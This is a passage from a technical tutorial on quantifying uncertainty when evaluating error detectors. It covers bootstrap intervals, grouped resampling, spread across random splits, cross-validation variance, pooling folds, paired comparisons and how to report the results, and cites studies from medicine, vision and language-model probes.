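More elaborate bootstrap intervals don't fully solve this. Platt, Hanley and Yang (2000), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity of a Quantitative Diagnostic Test*, turned to the bootstrap because the existing methods either coped badly with non-normal data or had low power. They used the BCa interval, which shifts the percentiles to correct for bias and skewness. Zhou and Qin tested it in simulations against their own interval, BTII. BTII adds about two successes and two failures to the counts and then takes 1.96 bootstrap standard deviations either side of the average. Their classes are the other way round, but the normal distributions in these simulations have equal spread, so the results apply to FPR90 too:

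| Cases in each class | True FPR90 | BCa intervals containing it | BTII intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 62% | 78% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 90% | 94% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 86% | 96% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 94% | 95% |

All of these intervals were supposed to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. They are least reliable for very good detectors on small samples, where many resamples contain no false alarms.

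Zhou and Qin also give an example from skin examinations of 21 patients with melanoma and 51 with benign lesions. The estimated sensitivity at 90 percent specificity was 0.71, but the BCa interval was 1.00 to 1.00, which excludes the estimate. The BTII interval was 0.285 to 0.934. In another example, with 41 patients who recovered poorly from a head injury and 19 who recovered well, the two intervals were almost the same.

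*A better confidence interval for the sensitivity at a fixed level* (2017) describes BTII as the best interval recommended until then and proposes two alternatives. When the classes are exchanged for error detection, BTII adds its four extra cases to the good predictions, so the adjustment makes a real difference with 20 good predictions but almost none with 900, however few errors there are.

### Resampling whole patients, documents or questions

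All of these methods assume that the predictions are independent, which is false when several come from the same patient, document or question. If a model misreads a contract, it may answer four questions about it wrongly with similar confidence, and those four errors provide little more information than one.

Suppose the 100 errors in the test set of 1,000 come from 25 documents with four errors each. In the extreme case where errors from the same document always get the same score, the test set effectively has 25 errors. The standard error of FPR90 then rises from 0.061 to about 0.12, and that of AUROC from 0.021 to about 0.041. More generally, if each document has c errors and the correlation between errors from the same document is r, the part of the variance that comes from the errors grows by a factor of 1 + (c − 1)r. For FPR90, r is the correlation in whether errors fall below the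 threshold.

The remedy is to resample whole groups. *Fallopian Tube Cytology for Exploratory Detection of Adnexal Malignancy* (2026) describes the procedure for a cancer test with several observations per patient. The program draws patients with replacement, keeps all the observations of each patient it draws, and recalculates every metric. *Validation of the PSMA PRIMARY Scoring System* (2025) does this for prostate scans, where each patient contributes two halves of the gland. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) also resampled patients, and one of its test sets had 2,489 scans from only 973 people.

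The evaluator should resample whatever would be new in a fresh test set. If the detector will meet new patients, the evaluator should resample patients, even when each label applies to a single scan. If a test set contains ten sampled answers to each question, or several models' answers to the same questions, the evaluator should resample questions. But if a company will use the detector only on further questions about the same 25 contracts, the evaluator should resample questions within each contract, which usually gives a narrower confidence interval.

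A group often contains both good and bad predictions, so the program can't draw the two classes separately. The number of errors therefore varies between resamples, as it would between fresh test sets. The number of groups that contain errors matters more than the number of errors. If all 100 errors came from five documents, even this bootstrap would be unreliable, because five documents are too few to show how much documents differ.

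## Where variation across random splits comes from

Papers often report a metric as an average over several random splits, such as an AUROC of 0.90 ± 0.02, where 0.02 is the standard deviation across splits. For each split, the evaluator randomly divides the data into a part for fitting and a part for testing, then recalculates the metric. The meaning of the 0.02 depends on what else the evaluator redoes for each split, but the 0.02 usually isn't the error to expect on new data.

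### What changes from one split to the next

Up to four things can change:

- The test examples. A test part that happens to contain several confident errors gives a lower AUROC and a higher FPR90.
- The data that fit the detector. A probe learns from a different sample of right and wrong predictions each time, so it ranks new ones a little differently.
- The data that fit the model. A retrained model makes different errors, so the detector has different positives to find.
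- The random seed. It sets a network's initial weights, the order of its training examples and, for methods that sample several answers, the answers themselves. Two runs on the same split can therefore differ.

The maximum softmax probability of a finished model needs no fitting, so a new split changes only the test examples. A probe on a frozen language model must also be refit on each new training set, but the model's right and wrong predictions stay the same. If the developer retrains the model as well, its predictions and the number of errors change too.

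| What the evaluator refits | What changes | Question the spread answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Test examples | How much does the result depend on which of these predictions land in the test part? |
| The detector | Test examples, the detector's training data, seed | How much do detectors built this way differ on this model's predictions? |
| The model and the detector | All four | How much do the results of the whole procedure differ, including the model's own errors? |

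### Splitting a fixed set of scores

Suppose the suspicion scores for the test set of 1,000 predictions are fixed, and the evaluator calculates a metric on random subsets, each containing a fraction f of the predictions. Let SE be the metric's standard error on all 1,000 predictions, and SD its standard deviation across the subsets.

The variance of AUROC or FPR90 is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the test set, as long as the error rate stays the same. A fresh test set with f × 1,000 predictions would therefore have a variance of SE²/f. A random part of a random test set is just as good as a fresh one of that size, so its result also has a variance of SE²/f around the true value. Part of that variance, SE², comes from the difference between the full test set and the true value. The rest, SD², comes from the difference between the part and the full test set. So

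SE²/f = SE² + SD²

SD = SE × √((1 − f)/f).

The standard error of FPR90 on the test set of 1,000 was 0.061 in the equal-spread model, which gives:

| Share of the data in each test part | SD relative to SE | SD of FPR90 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Every row uses the same detector and the same data. A paper could report ± 0.12 or ± 0.02 for the same result just by changing the share of the data used for testing, and the reported number matches the standard error only when that share is one half.

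The formula already works fairly well for AUROC in the list of 30. When five of the ten wrong predictions and ten of the 20 right ones are drawn at random, the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.073, close to the standard error of 0.071 that DeLong's method gave for the whole list. The formula works for FPR90 only with more wrong predictions, because with just five in each part the metric jumps between a few values.

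More splits add no information about new data. As their number grows, the average across the parts approaches the metric on all 1,000 predictions, which the evaluator could have calculated directly. With 100 random halves, the average typically differs from the full test set's FPR90 by about 0.061/√100 ≈ 0.006, but that FPR90 is still typically 0.061 away from the true value. For a fixed score, the evaluator may as well calculate the metric on the full test set and use the bootstrap to estimate its uncertainty.

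### Why refitted detectors give correlated results

A probe can't be tested on its own training examples, so evaluators split the labelled data into a training set and a test set. Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 labelled predictions, 500 of them bad. For each split, the evaluator fits the probe on a random 4,000 and measures FPR90 on the other 1,000, about 100 of which are bad.

Any two of these test parts share about 200 predictions, and any two training parts share about 3,200. If the 5,000 predictions happen to include unusually many obvious errors, nearly every split overstates the detector's performance, and averaging across splits doesn't correct this.

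Let V be the variance of one split's result over fresh data sets, and ρ the correlation between the results of two splits of the same data. The average over J splits has a variance of

V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).

If the splits were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance of the mean would be V/J, which is why people divide the standard deviation by √J. When ρ is above 0, extra splits shrink only the (1 − ρ)V/J term and leave ρV unchanged. The standard deviation across splits is also too small, because its square estimates V(1 − ρ) rather than V, leaving out the variation the splits share.

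In *Variation in prediction accuracy due to randomness in data division*, Goto (2024) trained diabetes classifiers on 100 random 70/30 splits of 768 patient records. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 for logistic regression without tuning across the splits and a few training options.

To make comparisons fairer, Goto proposed calculating a confidence interval from enough splits. For another classifier, AdaBoost, 19 splits gave an interval of 0.626 to 0.678. The calculation treats the splits as independent. Goto points out that the interval contains 0.640, the average over a much larger set of AdaBoost models. But those models come from the same 768 records, so the agreement shows only that 19 splits approximate the average over many splits, not how well the classifier would do on new patients.

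### Nadeau and Bengio's correction

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a larger standard error for the average:

SE = SD × √(1/J + n_test/n_train),

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training examples in each split. It follows from the variance formula above. Writing that formula in terms of SD² instead of V gives

SD² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

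A single data set doesn't reveal ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio set it to the share of the data in the test part. With 80/20 splits, ρ is 0.2 and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 0.25, which equals n_test/n_train. If the standard deviation of FPR90 across splits is 0.06, the results are:

| Splits | SD/√J | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.030 |

Going from 10 to 100 splits takes ten times the computation and barely changes the corrected value. For Goto's 19 splits, the correction would make the interval three times as wide, so it would run from about 0.57 to 0.73.

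The value chosen for ρ is an approximation. It would be correct if the detector were the same whatever examples it was trained on, so that results were similar only because the splits shared test examples. For a fixed score, the correction does recover the standard error on all the data. When each test part contains 20 percent of the data, the standard deviation across splits is twice that standard error, and with many splits the correction multiplies the standard deviation by √0.25, or one half.

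Refitting can raise or lower the true standard error. In the example with 5,000 predictions, the choice of test examples alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.055 under the equal-spread model. Refitting must contribute about 0.025 to bring the total to 0.06. If that contribution comes entirely from random seeds, it averages out over many splits, and the true standard error is about 0.027, slightly below the corrected 0.030.

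If this variation comes entirely from which examples are in the training part, and each example has a small, separate influence, the spread across splits understates the uncertainty because the training parts overlap so heavily. By the subset formula with f = 0.8, the observed 0.025 is only half of the actual 0.05, and the total standard error is about 0.057. The correction is therefore much safer for a detector that hardly depends on its training sample than for one that changes a lot when a few examples do. Running several seeds on the same split shows how much of the spread comes from the seed.

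The corrected standard error also applies to the average performance of probes trained on 4,000 examples, not to one particular probe, such as a final version the developer fits on all 5,000.

### Cross-validation has the same problem

In k-fold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the data into k parts and tests on each part once, fitting the detector on the rest. With five folds of the 5,000 predictions, the test sets don't overlap, but any two training sets share 3,000 of their 4,000 examples. Each fold's test examples also help train the detectors for the other four folds, so the results are still dependent.

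In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that this dependence can't be measured from one round of cross-validation. So no formula that uses only the results from that round gives the right variance on average for every distribution of data.

Their proof uses the errors on individual examples, but the results of whole folds are enough to see the difficulty. Let μ be the expected result of a fold, V its variance and C the covariance between two folds. The average over k folds has a variance of

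V/k + (k − 1)C/k.

The square of a fold's result has an expected value of V + μ², and the product of two different folds' results has an expected value of C + μ². Combining them with the weights in the formula gives the variance plus μ², but μ is the unknown quantity the evaluator is trying to estimate. Subtracting the products from the squares removes μ² but leaves V − C, which isn't enough to calculate the variance. In practice, five folds that are all 0.03 too optimistic can look exactly like five accurate ones.

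The proof still allows useful approximations, such as Nadeau and Bengio's formula for random splits, but they require an assumption about the correlation that the results can't confirm. Repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because the data stay the same.

The evaluator could get independent results by dividing the 5,000 predictions into five separate sets of 1,000 and making one 80/20 split within each. Dividing the standard deviation of the five results by √5 would then give a correct standard error. But each probe would learn from only 800 predictions, so the standard error would be for a worse detector, and each test part would contain only about 20 errors.

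### Spread across people in facial analysis

In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured the spread across random splits for classifiers that recognize facial action units (individual muscle movements such as pressing the lips together). They randomly divided the people in the BP4D+ data set into three folds, repeated this four times and retrained the classifier for every fold. The labels don't depend on the classifier, so the experiment resembles refitting a detector on a fixed model's predictions.

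With a ResNet50 network, the standard deviation of AUROC across folds averaged 0.017 over 12 action units. It was 0.005 for some common movements and 0.035 for pressing the lips together, which appeared in 3 to 6 percent of the test samples, depending on the fold. F1 at a fixed threshold varied about twice as much as AUROC, with an average standard deviation of 0.033.

The average standard deviation of AUROC rose from 0.017 with three folds to 0.026 with five, a factor of 1.5. Hinduja and colleagues attribute the increase to smaller test folds. The subset formula supports this, since reducing the test share from a third to a fifth should raise the standard deviation by a factor of 1.4 even if retraining had no effect. The formula also gives a standard error of roughly 0.012 for AUROC on all the people, regardless of the number of folds.

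Hinduja and colleagues multiply the standard deviation of F1 by 1.96 to get a "noise floor" of ± 0.065, and warn that many published improvements are smaller than this. The warning is sensible, but ± 0.065 is the margin for one action unit in one fold. It isn't the right margin for published scores, which vary less because they are averaged over folds and action units.

### Data and seeds in lie detection

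Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, separated the effect of the data from that of the seed. In one experiment, they trained probes to detect lies by four language models. They split 482 true-or-false statements into training and test sets in eight random ways and trained probes with eight seeds on each split, for 64 runs in every setting. The language models stayed fixed, and the seed affected only a probe's initial weights and which units dropout switched off during training.

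Over 1,120 settings, the median standard deviation of AUROC was 0.0081 across seeds and 0.0071 across data splits, after averaging the eight seeds for each split. The seed therefore mattered about as much as the split in a typical setting, and sometimes far more. The least stable probe, which had layers only three units wide and was trained on 100 transcripts, had a standard deviation in AUROC of 0.131 across seeds.

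Eight seeds on the same division share all their data, so 64 runs contain much less information than 64 independent experiments. If D is the number of divisions and S the number of seeds for each, the variance of the overall average is

(variance from the data)/D + (variance from the seed)/(D × S),

even if the divisions themselves are independent. Adding seeds reduces only the second term. Goyal and colleagues calculate that treating all 64 runs as independent would make the confidence interval a median of 2.1 times narrower. They avoid this by averaging the eight seeds first and basing the interval on the eight averages.

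They still divide by √8 to get their interval, although all eight splits use the same 482 statements. With 145 test and 337 training statements, Nadeau and Bengio's correction would widen the interval by another factor of 2.1, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. The published interval is adequate for estimating how much the average would change if they split these statements again, but it is too narrow for predicting performance on new statements.

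In another experiment, on detecting manipulated answers from small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues generated everything afresh for each of the eight outer runs, including 1,500 classifiers and 2,000 queries. Those runs are independent, so dividing by √8 is correct. In a third experiment, on estimating how differently classifiers treat two groups, they retrained the classifiers each time but kept the same pool of queries, so the interval leaves out the variation from the queries. They use the label "exogenous seed" for the outer runs in all three experiments, so a reader has to check what is redrawn in each one.

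### Retrained networks and unfamiliar images

Retraining the underlying network can produce a much larger spread. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, tested seven detectors of unfamiliar images and changed one source of variation at a time. They report the true-negative rate at 95 percent recall, which is 1 − FPR95 and so has the same standard deviation as FPR95. These are some of the standard deviations, in percentage points:

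| Network and unfamiliar images | Detector | New selection of unfamiliar test images | New training seed | New train-test split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SVHN | Nearest neighbours | 0.5 | 19.2 | 7.0 |
| ResNet, SVHN | Maximum softmax probability | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.4 | 0.5 | 22.7 |

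When only the selection of unfamiliar images changed and the network stayed the same, no detector had a standard deviation above 0.5 points. Training the network with new seeds caused much more variation in the nearest-neighbour detector, which relies on an image's distance from familiar ones inside the network. Its rate averaged 19.3 percent, with a standard deviation almost as large. An evaluator who varied only the images would miss this instability.

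The network's accuracy, by contrast, barely varied across the same seeds, averaging 92.7 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Training pushes every network towards the same classifications of familiar images, but it doesn't constrain how the network represents images unlike any it has seen. The ranking of the detectors also changed from seed to seed. On SVHN, one detector was the best of the seven with one ResNet and the worst with another.

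For MobileNet with new splits, the standard deviation was 22.7 points, and the highest and lowest results were 53.4 points apart. A standard deviation can't be much more than half the range, and it comes this close to half only when most results are near the two extremes. The standard deviation is therefore a poor description of these results, and the average of 32.9 percent was not typical. Szyc and colleagues don't identify what set the high and low splits apart, and a fault in a few runs could produce the same pattern.

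These spreads may not apply to detectors of bad predictions. An SVHN image counts as unfamiliar whatever the network predicts, so retraining doesn't change which images are positives. When the positives are the network's own errors, retraining changes them too, which adds another source of variation.

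## How to report and compare results over splits

An AUROC of 0.88 ± 0.02 is ambiguous unless the paper explains the 0.02. It may be the standard deviation of several results, the standard error of their average or half the width of a 95 percent confidence interval. The results may come from different splits, training seeds or bootstrap samples.

### What the plus-or-minus figure measures

Suppose 0.88 is the average over 10 random splits, each with 80 percent of the data for fitting and 20 percent for testing. The last column below uses Nadeau and Bengio's corrected standard error, multiplied by 2.26 instead of 1.96 because the standard deviation comes from only 10 results.

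| What the 0.02 is | Standard deviation across splits | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.020 | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| Half of an uncorrected 95% interval | 0.028 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Standard deviation divided by √10 | 0.063 | 0.80 to 0.96 |

The same printed result can therefore be fairly precise or nearly useless.

*SURE*, by Li and colleagues, reports the mean and standard deviation over three training runs. For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 92.20 ± 0.55 percent and an FPR95 of 38.7 ± 2.9 percent. Their method has an AUROC of 95.08 ± 0.04 percent and an FPR95 of 28.6 ± 0.7 percent. The ten-point gap in FPR95 is much larger than either standard deviation, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it. But the standard deviations don't include variation from the choice of test images, because every run used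 the same ones. The baseline network made about 511 errors on those images, and with that many errors, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.8 points for its AUROC, which is larger than the 0.55 reported across runs.

A standard deviation from three runs is also very rough. If the results are normally distributed, a measured value of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.02 to 0.25. Reporting standard deviations still helps readers spot mistakes. For example, one method has the same four means and four standard deviations on CIFAR-10 for two different networks, which is almost certainly a copying error.

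Phillips and colleagues report some standard deviations across language models and others from the bootstrap. Their method, SSD, predicts how varied a language model's answers will be before the model writes any. On TriviaQA, the standard deviation of its AUROC is 0.024 across seven models, and the bootstrap standard deviations for individual models are 0.016 to 0.019, so some of the spread across models is sampling noise.

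*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) reports 95 percent intervals over 100 runs of a detector that finds CT scans unlike those the segmentation model is meant for. On scans of patients with blocked lung arteries, the detector's AUROC is 95.8 percent (interval 92.6 to 98.5). Such intervals are labeled bootstrap confidence intervals in one table and percentile intervals in another. Their width suggests that they contain the middle 95 percent of the individual runs. If so, they show where one more run would probably fall, and an interval for the average of 100 independent runs would be about a tenth as wide.

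The study also cites non-overlapping intervals as evidence that its detector is better. On chest scans of patients without COVID-19, however, the intervals overlap, running from 89.9 to 96.0 for the new detector and from 87.1 to 94.4 for one based on hand-designed image features. The overlap doesn't show that the two are equally good. Each run used the same random seed for every detector, so the differences between the detectors within each run would have been better evidence than whether the intervals overlap.

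### Averaging results or pooling scores

An evaluator with results from several splits can average the AUROCs of the test parts, or pool all the scores into one ranking and calculate AUROC once. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found that most papers they surveyed didn't specify how they combined the folds. Even within WEKA, a machine-learning toolkit, one interface averaged the AUROCs and another pooled the scores.

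Pooling causes trouble when the evaluator refits the detector for each fold, because the scores may then have different scales. Suppose two folds each contain five wrong predictions and ten right ones:

| | Score of wrong predictions | Score of right predictions | AUROC | FPR90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fold | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Second fold | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both folds pooled | 0.8 or 0.4 | 0.6 or 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

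Each detector ranks its own fold perfectly. But in the pooled list, the second fold's five wrong predictions score below the first fold's ten right ones, so 50 of the 200 pairs are in the wrong order. With ten equal folds, 90 percent of the pairs would contain scores from different detectors.

Forman and Scholz tested a text classifier over four folds. The scores in two folds were shifted far from the rest, and the pooled AUROC was only 80 percent. They recommend averaging the folds' AUROCs unless the scores are supposed to be comparable across folds and the evaluator wants to penalize detectors whose scores aren't. Pooling is also fine for a score that needs no fitting, such as the softmax confidence of an already trained model, because all the scores come from the same detector.

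Pooling can even make a useless detector look worse than chance. Suppose a detector ignores its input and outputs the share of bad predictions in its training data. The evaluator tests it on the list of 30 by leaving out one prediction at a time. If the left-out prediction is wrong, 9 of the other 29 are wrong and the score is 0.31. If it is right, 10 of the other 29 are wrong and the score is 0.34. Every right prediction gets a higher suspicion score than every wrong one, so the pooled AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5.

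When each fold holds only one prediction, averaging can't replace pooling, because a single prediction has no AUROC. The alternative is leave-pair-out cross-validation, which removes one wrong and one right prediction, fits the detector on the rest, checks which of the two gets the higher score, and repeats this for every such pair. Both scores in a pair come from the same fitted detector, so a detector that ignores its input produces only ties and gets an AUROC of 0.5.

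*A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies* (2009) recommended leave-pair-out cross-validation for small biological data sets. In *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques*, Airola, Pahikkala and colleagues (2011) found in a large simulation study that many standard forms of cross-validation give AUROC estimates with large bias or variance, while leave-pair-out is almost unbiased. Leave-pair-out takes 200 fits for the list of 30 but 90,000 for the test set of 1,000, so it suits small data sets. It also doesn't produce a single ranking of all the predictions, so it can't give FPR90.

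Precision at a threshold also depends on how the folds are combined. In another example from Forman and Scholz, a classifier found 14 of 15 positives over four folds and raised 19 false alarms. Precision averaged over the folds was 60 percent, but only 14 of the 33 flags, or 42 percent, were correct. The average gives a fold with three flags the same weight as one with 17. Someone who has to check all the flags needs the 42 percent figure.

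### Averaging FPR90 when errors are few

Averaging solves the problem of different scales, but an average FPR90 can be biased if each test part contains few errors. In the list of 30, FPR90 is 0.35. Suppose the evaluator repeatedly draws half of the wrong predictions and half of the right ones. To reach 90 percent recall, the detector then has to catch all five errors in each draw. Half of the draws include the least suspicious error, and the false-positive rate in those draws averages 0.60. The average over all draws is 0.42.

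The bias can go either way. For the equal-spread detector with an AUROC of 0.90, the true FPR90 is 0.30, but the average over many independent test sets depends on how many errors each contains:

| Errors in each test set | Errors the detector must catch | Average FPR90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.29 |

With ten errors per split instead of nine, the same detector's average false-positive rate at 90 percent recall falls from 0.39 to 0.23, because the detector can now miss one error and still reach 90 percent recall. Using more splits makes the average more stable but doesn't remove this bias. AUROC has no such bias for a fixed detector, because every pair of an error and a correct prediction counts equally, however many errors there are.

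For FPR90, the evaluator should therefore use fewer, larger test parts, and compare only averages based on the same number of errors. Chapagai and colleagues report an error detector's AUROC only if there are at least 20 wrong and 20 correct decisions. That minimum is sensible for AUROC but, judging by the table, seems too low for FPR90.

### Stratified and grouped splits

A stratified split puts the same share of bad predictions in every part. Without stratification, if 1 percent of predictions are bad, a test part of 100 predictions has a 37 percent chance of containing no bad ones, which leaves AUROC undefined. Forman and Scholz warn that some software then skips the fold or silently substitutes a zero. Stratification also reduces the variation between folds. In the leave-one-out example, it would have prevented the AUROC of 0 if each fold had contained one wrong and two right predictions.

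An evaluator can't stratify by error if the developer retrains the model for each split, because nobody knows which predictions will be wrong until training has finished. The evaluator can instead stratify by something known in advance, such as the true class or the type of question.

Related examples also need to stay on the same side of the split. Suppose the errors come in groups of four from the same contract, and the evaluator randomly assigns 80 percent of the predictions to training and 20 percent to testing. Each error in the test set then has a 99 percent chance of having at least one of the other three in the training set. A probe can score well by recognizing contracts on which the model fails, but this won't help it detect errors on a new contract.

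The evaluator should therefore assign each contract, patient or question wholly to one side of the split. Agnimo and colleagues kept all responses to the same query together, and Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan split their scans by patient. The groups are less obvious in map data, where neighbouring places are similar. In a later article on such data, Airola and coauthors list this similarity and the pooling of folds as the two main sources of bias in cross-validated AUROC.

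Grouping by patient makes it harder to stratify exactly, because a patient may contribute several errors or none. Chapagai and colleagues generated 50 random splits by patient and kept the one whose training and test sets had the most similar rates of 14 chest findings. This is harmless because the choice doesn't depend on the detector's results, as it would if they had kept the split with the best AUROC.

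### Comparing two detectors on the same splits

Separate error bars are a poor way to compare detectors tested on the same predictions. A test set with several very confident errors lowers both detectors' AUROCs, and subtracting one AUROC from the other removes this shared effect.

Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 predictions from one fixed model, 500 of them wrong, and tests detectors A and B on the same 10 random 80/20 splits. These are the AUROC values, in percent:

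| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.1 | 90.2 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| B | 86.3 | 90.6 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 88.2 | 92.4 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 88.6 |
| B − A | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

A averages 88.0 with a standard deviation of 1.9, and B averages 89.2 with a standard deviation of 1.8. Their corrected 95 percent intervals overlap heavily, at 85.5 to 90.5 and 86.8 to 91.6. But the difference averages 1.2 points with a standard deviation of only 0.61. Its corrected standard error is

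0.61 × √(1/10 + 1,000/4,000) = 0.36,

so the 95 percent interval for the difference is 1.2 ± 2.26 × 0.36, or 0.4 to 2.0 points. B is better, though perhaps not by much. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 would have given an interval of 0.8 to 1.6, which is too narrow because the splits share data. For the same reason, B's ten wins in ten splits are weaker evidence than ten wins on separate data sets.

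With a single test set, the evaluator can do the same with the bootstrap by calculating the metric for both detectors on each resample and keeping the difference. Chapagai et al. and Agnimo et al. both do this. In the chest X-ray study, adding the measure of the visual explanation to the error detector changed its AUROC at the original hospital by 0.002, with an interval of −0.001 to 0.005. The interval for the AUROC of the classifier's confidence alone was almost five times as wide. The paired intervals ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 at any hospital, which is more informative than reporting no significant difference.

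Pairing helps only if the two detectors do well and badly on the same splits. It doesn't help with Phillips and colleagues' results across language models. On TriviaQA, the difference in AUROC between SSD and the method it imitates ranges from −3.3 to +7.1 points over the seven models. The standard deviation of this difference is 3.3 points, larger than that of either method's AUROC. The average difference of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance, and which method is better may depend on the model.

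### Correcting for many comparisons

The interval for A and B assumes that the evaluator planned just one comparison. Suppose the evaluator instead tests 20 new detectors against a baseline, each at the 5 percent level, and none is actually better or worse than the baseline. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 64 percent.

Holm's procedure keeps that chance at or below 5 percent, even if the tests are related. It uses p-values. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two detectors are equally good. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/k, where k is the number of comparisons, the second with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose B is one of four new detectors tested against A. B's p-value is about 0.009, and the others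 have 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. The first two limits are 0.0125 and 0.0167, so B passes and the second detector doesn't. Without the correction, three of the four would have seemed different from A.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of detectors. Ranking the 46 scores tested by Agnimo and colleagues involves 1,035 comparisons for each combination of dataset and model. The top detector's measured AUROC is also likely to be too high. If 46 equally good detectors each had an independent standard error of 0.02, the best would typically score about 0.04 above its true AUROC. Real detectors share test examples, so the effect is usually smaller, but it is safer to choose the best detector on validation data and report its performance on a separate test set.

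### A results table

This table reports the comparison of A and B, with made-up values for FPR90 and for a threshold fixed in advance.

| | Detector A | Detector B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, mean ± SD | 0.880 ± 0.019 | 0.892 ± 0.018 | 0.012 ± 0.006 |
| 95% interval | 0.855 to 0.905 | 0.868 to 0.916 | 0.004 to 0.020 |
| FPR90, mean ± SD | 0.35 ± 0.06 | 0.32 ± 0.06 | −0.03 ± 0.035 |
| 95% interval | 0.27 to 0.43 | 0.24 to 0.40 | −0.08 to 0.02 |
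| Recall at the fixed threshold | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| False-positive rate at the fixed threshold | 0.34 | 0.31 | −0.03 |

*Caption: Detection of wrong predictions by one fixed model. Positive class: wrong predictions. Data: 5,000 predictions, 500 of them wrong. Design: 10 random splits, the same for both detectors, with about 4,000 predictions for fitting and 1,000 for testing; all predictions about a document on the same side; 95 to 105 wrong predictions in each test part; one training seed per split. Values: averages of the results within each test part, ± the standard deviation across splits. Intervals: 95 percent t intervals with Nadeau and Bengio's correction, for one planned comparison. FPR90: false-positive rate at the highest threshold with at least 90 percent recall on the test part. Fixed threshold: 90 percent recall on 1,000 of the fitting predictions, which the detector did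 not train on.*

B has the better AUROC, but the data don't settle whether it has the better FPR90. The caption is long because each item prevents a particular misreading:

| Item | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Positive class | Taking FPR90 for the share of wrong predictions that the system accepts |
| One fixed model | Attributing a difference between two models' errors to the detectors |
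| Number of wrong predictions per test part | Judging precision by the 1,000 predictions, when the 100 or so errors mostly determine it |
| Standard deviation across splits | Taking ± 0.019 for a margin of error |
| Interval and its method | Treating the 10 splits as 10 independent data sets |
| Number of splits and share of data in each part | Comparing the spread with one from larger or smaller test parts |
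| Documents kept together | Doubting that the result applies to new documents, or assuming so when a paper split them at random |
| Same splits for both detectors | Concluding from the overlapping intervals that A and B are equally good |
| Results calculated within each test part | Comparing the averages with a pooled AUROC |
| One planned comparison | Mistaking the best of many attempts for a single test |
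| Rule for FPR90 and source of the fixed threshold | Expecting exactly 90 percent recall in use from a threshold that requires the test labels |
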